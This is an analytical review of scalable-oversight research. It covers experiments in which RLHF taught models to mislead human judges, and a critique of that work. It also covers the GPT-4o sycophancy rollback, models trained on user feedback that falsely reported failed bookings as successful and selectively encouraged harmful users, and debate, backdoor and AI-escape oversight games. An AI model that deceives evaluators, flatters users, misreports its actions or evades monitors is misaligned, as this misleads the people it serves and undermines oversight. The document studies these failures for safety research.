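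Some knowledge can't be quoted. Michael and colleagues gave the examples of an expert's trained intuition, knowledge of a language, and practical skill at a specialized task. A model may likewise have learned a pattern from millions of cases without being able to point to any passage that demonstrates it. A milder form of the problem occurs even in debates about stories. Of the debates that judges got wrong in Khan and colleagues' experiment, 26% had a right answer that was hard to demonstrate with quotations, and 14% had one that required large inferences or guesses beyond the text.

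A judge might assess such knowledge by a track record instead of a quotation. If a doctor senses that a patient is about to get worse but can't explain why, the hospital can count how often the doctor is right. A judge could do the same with a model's predictions. But this works only where the outcome becomes known, and a model that predicted honestly in those cases could still mislead the judge in the others.

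## How well early tests predicted later failures

Sandwiching experiments also have a short track record. If the detection argument is right, the failures that researchers saw in early experiments should have appeared later in ordinary training or in products. Enough time has passed to check a few cases.

### What would count as a hit

A test and a later outcome can combine in four ways:

| | The failure occurred later | The failure did not occur later |
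|---|---|---|
| The test showed it | Hit | False alarm |
| The test did not show it | Miss | Correct all-clear |

An early test should count as having predicted a later failure only under strict conditions, because loose resemblances are easy to find. The test must come first, and the later failure must have the same cause as the one in the test and happen in a system that nobody set up to fail. The test should also have shown something people didn't already expect. A 2022 test suggesting that some chatbot would eventually mislead someone wouldn't count, because anyone could have predicted that.

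A later failure counts as a miss only if the experiment could have detected it. For example, an experiment on reading-comprehension questions can't detect a security flaw, so a later security flaw isn't a miss. A false alarm is a failure in the experiment that goes away when researchers use better models or a better protocol.

Applying these definitions takes some judgement, because the main experiments reported trends and concerns rather than dated forecasts. Nobody can calculate a hit rate either, because there are only a handful of cases, and when a test correctly predicts no failure, nothing happens for anyone to notice.

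### Convincing wrong answers without an assigned liar

The best candidate for an early test that predicted a later failure is the consultancy experiments, which showed that people often believe a skilled expert who defends a false answer. In those experiments, the experimenters had assigned the answer. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether training on human approval would produce convincing falsehoods when nobody told the model to defend one.

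They used two tasks with answer keys, so that they could separate being right from seeming right. In one, a model answered a two-option question about a QuALITY story and argued for its answer. In the other, it wrote a program to solve a problem from APPS, a set of coding problems that come with about 34 tests each. The experiment had four steps:

1. The researchers trained a model with seven billion parameters to imitate good examples. For the stories, these were answers and arguments from the debates that Michael and colleagues collected in 2023.
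2. They built an automatic reward to stand in for human approval. For the stories they tried two versions, one trained on human verdicts from Khan and colleagues' experiment and one trained on general preferences from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two models' replies. For the programs, the reward depended on passing the two easiest tests, because people in a pilot had usually checked programs with a few simple tests.
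3. They trained the model to earn as much of this reward as possible.
4. People judged the model's output on 250 questions per task, without knowing whether it came from before or after the training in step 3.

The 35 people who judged the stories had three minutes per question and could consult the text. Ten computer science or electronic engineering students had ten minutes per program and could run it.

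| Before and after training | Stories, reward from Khan's verdicts | Stories, general reward | Programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| People judged the output wrongly | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| People accepted a wrong output | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Approval rose by 6 to 14 points, while the model's accuracy barely improved. People spent as long on the later outputs as on the earlier ones, or slightly longer, so carelessness doesn't explain the rise. The model had learned to invent more plausible evidence, choose quotations selectively and stop contradicting itself. Its faulty programs were harder to read, and some passed every test the students wrote. When the researchers rewarded answers for being correct instead of for appearing correct, the model's mistakes fooled people far less often.

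Wen and colleagues also tried to catch the misleading programs with a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activity. A similar probe had worked almost perfectly on a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed code, but this one did little better than guessing. Researchers therefore can't assume that a detector developed on deliberately trained deception will also catch deception that nobody intended to train.

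### Why the hit is in doubt

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, argue that bugs in the training may explain much of the original result. They had planned to build on the experiment, but when they reran it, the trained model answered with the same letter about 98% of the time, which led them to look at the code.

The training software had cut each story to about 482 tokens (words or pieces of words), from an average of about 5,000. Chandna and colleagues used GPT-4o to compare the cut and full versions, and it classed 86% to 88% of the questions as unanswerable from what remained. The reward model was given the question, the two answers and the argument, but none of the story. The model being trained usually couldn't find the right answer, and the reward couldn't favour right answers over wrong ones, so training could teach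 the model little except how to sound convincing.

They then repeated the training for one of the three settings, the stories with the general reward, but gave both models the full story, switched to the newer Llama 3.1 and let it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they cut the stories again but kept the other changes, the model learned very little, though its accuracy no longer fell as its reward rose. The original result therefore seems to have depended on both the missing text and the older setup.

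This objection is serious but incomplete. Chandna and colleagues didn't repeat the trials with people or retrain a model in the other two settings. The programming task had a milder version of the same fault, since about a third of its problem descriptions were cut short, so its result may be more trustworthy. Chandna and colleagues also accept the general claim that optimizing for human feedback gives models an incentive to mislead.

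Wen's team withheld the story from the reward model partly because of earlier sandwiching work, explaining that the judges in Khan and colleagues' experiment hadn't seen one either. But those judges were given verified quotations and, in debates, an opponent's reply. Unfortunately, Wen's team reused the information gap without these tools, which had helped the judges cope with it, so the reward model had no way to check anything.

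The evidence supports a narrower claim than the paper's title. People did accept more wrong outputs after the training, but the training was less ordinary than it appeared. I would count this as a partly correct prediction, because it shows that approval can reward wrong answers when the approver can't check them. In a reading test, anyone can fix that problem by giving the approver the rest of the story. It would be much harder to fix on a task beyond every human expert. Even then, the comparison isn't exact, because a highly capable system might be able to determine the right answer, while this model mostly couldn't.

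### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

In April 2025 a failure of this general type reached the public. OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, on 24 and 25 April, and began withdrawing it on 28 April because the model had become too eager to please. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

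The update combined several changes, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that together these changes had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and noted that users' ratings can favour agreeable answers. This was an early assessment, and OpenAI didn't separate the effect of the ratings from that of the other changes. In its first statement, quoted by Willison in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, the company had also blamed too much attention to "short-term feedback".

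OpenAI's standard evaluations looked good before release, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that the model felt slightly off, but the company had no release test for sycophancy to confirm their impression. It released the update because users had responded well, and later called this the wrong decision. Sycophancy also broke OpenAI's own rules. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at the company, told Fortune (2025) that its specification for its models had an entire section against sycophancy.

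This is similar to consultancy. In both cases, one adviser speaks without an opponent, and selecting for approval can make the advice worse while the person receiving it remains satisfied. A developer who measures only approval won't see that the advice has become worse.

But a consultant tries to move the judge towards an assigned answer, while a sycophantic model moves towards whatever the user already thinks or wants. Consultancy experiments also measure mistakes on questions with a right answer, and encouraging someone's anger isn't that sort of mistake. Researchers had documented sycophancy before anyone tested consultancy, and OpenAI had been discussing the risk in GPT-4o for some time. Consultancy research resembles the episode, but it is hard to say that the research predicted it.

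A much closer warning had appeared the previous November. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained a small language model on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In one setting, the model tried to book a trip and the booking tool failed. Users couldn't see the failure and tended to react badly when told about it, so the model learned to say that the booking had gone through. In another, the model learned to encourage users who wanted to do something harmful. When only 2% of users rewarded this, it learned to recognize and encourage those users while giving the rest suitable advice.

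Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity often found these models no worse than before. This research on user feedback thus successfully predicted both the feedback signal and the reassuring evaluations in the GPT-4o case, although its users were simulated and GPT-4o's problem was less selective. It wasn't a sandwiching experiment, because it didn't test whether non-experts could supervise the model as well as experts could.

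Carroll worked on both this experiment and the critique of Wen and colleagues, so he isn't sceptical of the whole idea. The critique accepts that optimizing for users' ratings has already misled people in real products, but questions how much the same happens in standard RLHF, where the ratings come from hired annotators.

Sandwiching's rule that someone who knows more should inspect the result held up best. OpenAI's expert testers noticed something that the users' ratings had hidden, though the testers weren't a full outer loop.

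### A reassuring test in 2023

The 2023 test of GPT-4 as a consultant is the clearest candidate for an early test that failed to predict a later failure. GPT-4 argued so poorly for wrong answers that relying on a single model adviser looked fairly safe, but Khan and colleagues' GPT-4-Turbo consultants soon misled judges far more often.

Michael and colleagues weren't reassured, however, because their human consultants had been much more convincing than GPT-4. The human trials predicted the next model better than the GPT-4 trials did. I would therefore count the GPT-4 result as a failed prediction and the whole experiment as closer to a successful one.

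Oversight should be tested against the most skilled deceiver available. In 2023 that was a university debater, but it may now be another model. Developers therefore need other ways to anticipate later failures, such as selecting the best of many arguments or training a consultant specifically to win.

### Whether debate's early failure was a false alarm

Debate failed to help judges in two experiments by Parrish and colleagues in 2022, but it helped them in several later experiments. The later teams hid the source story from the judge, so although abandoning debate after 2022 would have been premature, the early results might still hold for judges who can see the source.

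Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, offer the best evidence on this. Working at Google DeepMind, they ran nine sets of questions, with 128 questions from each:

- In three sets, including QuALITY, the debaters could read an article and the judge couldn't, so the judge lacked information.
- Five sets covered general knowledge, common misconceptions, logic, mathematics and graduate-level science. The judge saw everything the debaters saw and lacked only their skill or background knowledge.
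- One set combined text with images, which both sides could see.

Gemini Pro 1.5 played the debaters, and four models of different strengths acted as judges. The researchers compared debate with consultancy and with letting the judge answer alone. The second comparison matters more here because it shows whether the judge needed the debate.

| Judge | Effect of debate when the judge lacks the article | Effect on text questions the judge sees in full |
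|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | No improvement | Less accurate |
| GPT-3.5 | More accurate | More accurate (p = 0.037) |
| Gemini Pro 1.0 | More accurate | No clear difference (p = 0.1) |
| Gemini Pro 1.5 | More accurate | Less accurate |

Kenton and colleagues considered the middle two judges the most informative, because Gemma was probably too weak to follow the debates and Gemini Pro 1.5 was judging copies of itself. For the middle two, debate helped little or not at all when the judge already had the information. On the questions with images, the difference was also too small to distinguish from chance (p = 0.11). Where an article existed, every judge did best by reading it without any debate.

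The 2022 result was therefore a false alarm about debate in general, but it may have been a valid warning about judges who can read the source themselves. The comparison is imperfect because Parrish and colleagues studied people in a hurry, while Kenton and colleagues studied models that had probably had little training in judging debates. A later experiment by Elasky and colleagues found clear benefits from debate for three of five pairs of models on problems the judge could see in full. How much debate helps seems to depend on the debater and judge as well as on what the judge lacks.

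The same experiment only partly reproduced a more hopeful finding by Khan and colleagues, that judges became more accurate as debaters became more persuasive. Kenton and colleagues saw this mainly when the judge lacked the article, and the effect was weaker. Stronger debaters made little difference on the other text questions. A real trend on QuALITY can therefore be a poor predictor of results in mathematics.

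A failure seen when consultants were assigned wrong answers also appeared in "open consultancy", where the consultant argues for the answer it would have chosen itself. Kenton and colleagues studied this by picking out the sessions in which the assigned answer matched the model's own. The consultant's choice was right on 84% of the text questions without an article, but judges were about equally convinced whether it was right or wrong. They did worse against the consultant's own mistakes than against assigned ones, so assigning wrong answers had not exaggerated the danger in this experiment. The reason may be that the model's own mistakes fell on harder questions.

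Having a second model argue against the chosen answer helped judges notice mistakes but also led them to reject more correct answers. The judges were all models, so this result doesn't show how often people would make the same errors.

### Predicting across a larger gap

Most of these experiments test one gap between supervisor and system at a time. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tried to measure how success changes as the gap grows. In their experiments, a weaker "Guard" tries to stop a stronger "Houdini" from getting past it. They used four games:

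- In Mafia, villagers try to identify a hidden killer.
- In debate, a judge tries to pick the right answer.
- In a coding game, a reviewer looks for a backdoor, meaning hidden harmful behaviour in a program.
- In a war game, a monitor tries to stop a fictional AI from escaping.

They had many pairs of models play each game, turned the results into separate Elo ratings for guarding and evading, and plotted these ratings against each model's general rating on Chatbot Arena. The curve they proposed is flat while a model is too weak to play, rises in a straight line as the model becomes more capable, and flattens again once the model plays as well as anyone can.

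They used the fitted lines to estimate the chance of successfully supervising a system rated 400 points above the starting Guard. With a gap that size, people would prefer the stronger model's reply about 91% of the time. In the plan they studied, each model that passes inspection helps oversee a slightly stronger one. Every step must succeed, so they multiplied the chances of success at each step and chose the number of steps that gave the highest overall chance.

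For debate, the estimate at that distance was 51.7%, barely above the 50% a judge would get by guessing. The 9.4% for the war game isn't directly comparable, because a random player almost never wins the games other than debate.

These are rough estimates, and they depend heavily on the lines staying straight. Suppose a Houdini's skill rises by 0.2 rating points more per point of general ability than the fitted line implies, an error that could be too small to notice among today's models. In a single game that the line predicts to be even, the Guard's chance of winning would be 39% instead of 50% against a Houdini 400 points beyond the models tested, and 24% against one 1,000 points beyond them.

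The calculation also assumes that the links fail independently. The Houdinis deceived only because a prompt told them to. In the coding game, stronger models wrote more backdoors that worked, but they weren't better at hiding them. A model that became good at hiding them could depart from the earlier trend. Models that recognize a test may also behave differently in it than in ordinary use, a problem OpenAI acknowledges.

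Despite these problems, a curve has an advantage over a single pass or failure because researchers can test each new model on the same games and see whether the result falls near the line. If it doesn't, they learn that the forecast is unreliable before they depend on it for a much stronger system.

### Warnings that nobody acts on

Yudkowsky worried that people would see warning signs and carry on. The GPT-4o episode was a mild example of this, because OpenAI knew about its testers' concerns and released the update anyway.

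The testers had an impression that something was wrong, while the people who favoured release had encouraging numbers. An experiment can turn such an impression into a measured failure with examples, which is harder to overrule. Even then, people may not act on it. Williams and colleagues had published measurements about five months before the update, although OpenAI did not say in its account whether anyone involved had read them.

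Developers sometimes change course after a failure. OpenAI said after the withdrawal that it would add sycophancy tests to its release process and let problems such as deception or unreliability block a launch, even when user trials looked good. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, it also promised changes to training and to the model's standing instructions.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* describes a later case in which existing tests missed failures that staff saw during limited internal use of a model built for long tasks. The company paused access, turned the incidents into new tests, and added monitoring before restoring limited access. OpenAI reports that better results on these tests led to safer behaviour in actual use.

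Both cases show that a company can act on evidence of failure, but the evidence came from models already in use. In the GPT-4o case, the company responded only after the public had encountered the problem. Neither case shows a developer changing its training because judges had believed a dishonest consultant or because a debate had gone wrong. Such a change would be the best evidence that sandwiching gives people time to respond.

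OpenAI has since tried a more direct way of predicting failures. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, researchers replayed earlier conversations using a new model to estimate how often it would misbehave after release, then compared the estimates with what happened. In a study of GPT-5.4, they tracked 20 categories of undesired behaviour, such as lying about the use of tools. For categories whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, they correctly predicted the direction of the change 92% of the time.

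This measures predictive accuracy much better than anything in the sandwiching record, because the researchers made predictions and then checked them. But the method can count only misbehaviour that a person or an automatic grader can recognize in a conversation, while sandwiching is meant for errors that the usual supervisor would overlook. Researchers could combine the two by having experts check a sample of the replayed conversations, particularly those in which the usual graders found nothing wrong.

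A discouraging result could be useful even before anyone knows how to fix the fault. In an essay on using AI to do alignment research, Carlsmith allows that experiments might show that even the best oversight methods don't help much. He compares the problem to asking a large team of average online workers to evaluate new research in string theory. They might fail even if they broke the job into small pieces or listened to AI systems debate it. Such evidence could give developers a reason to hold back a system, though they would still have to be willing to.

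### When a pass creates false confidence

The opposite danger is trusting a method too much because it passed. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) points out that it is hard to verify that an oversight method works on the tasks it is meant for, which are the ones people struggle to evaluate. A developer could come to rely on a result from easier questions because no better evidence exists.

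The harm depends on what the developer would have done without the test. In the invented example from earlier, about 42% of the protocols that passed wouldn't have worked on a system more capable than every human. A developer who would have used every protocol anyway is better off, because the test led them to drop the ones that failed. But a developer may be worse off if they would have waited without the test and go ahead because of a pass.

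Training can make passing a safety test even less meaningful. Williams and colleagues tried to correct their manipulative models by mixing ordinary safety examples into the training. The harmful behaviour fell only a little, but the models scored better on safety tests. The researchers warned that this could give "a false sense of security". Wen and colleagues warned that developers who spot-check a model's answers can be misled in the same way as human raters.

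An easy comparison can also make a method look stronger than it is. Debate beat consultancy on every set of questions in Kenton and colleagues' experiment, but they acknowledged that consultancy was probably a weak baseline. Debate did not give the judge a large advantage over answering alone, or accuracy close to that of a judge who had read the article, either of which would have been better evidence.

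The best reply to this objection is to claim less. Bowman and colleagues concluded from their 2022 trial only that scalable oversight looked possible to study with the models of the time, and no failure since contradicts that. Researchers can't control how a company uses their results, but they can report how often judges accepted wrong answers alongside overall accuracy, and list the conditions in which the method is untested. A company can also decide before a test what a pass would allow it to do. Otherwise it may be tempted, as OpenAI was with its user trial, to treat the most encouraging number as permission to go ahead.
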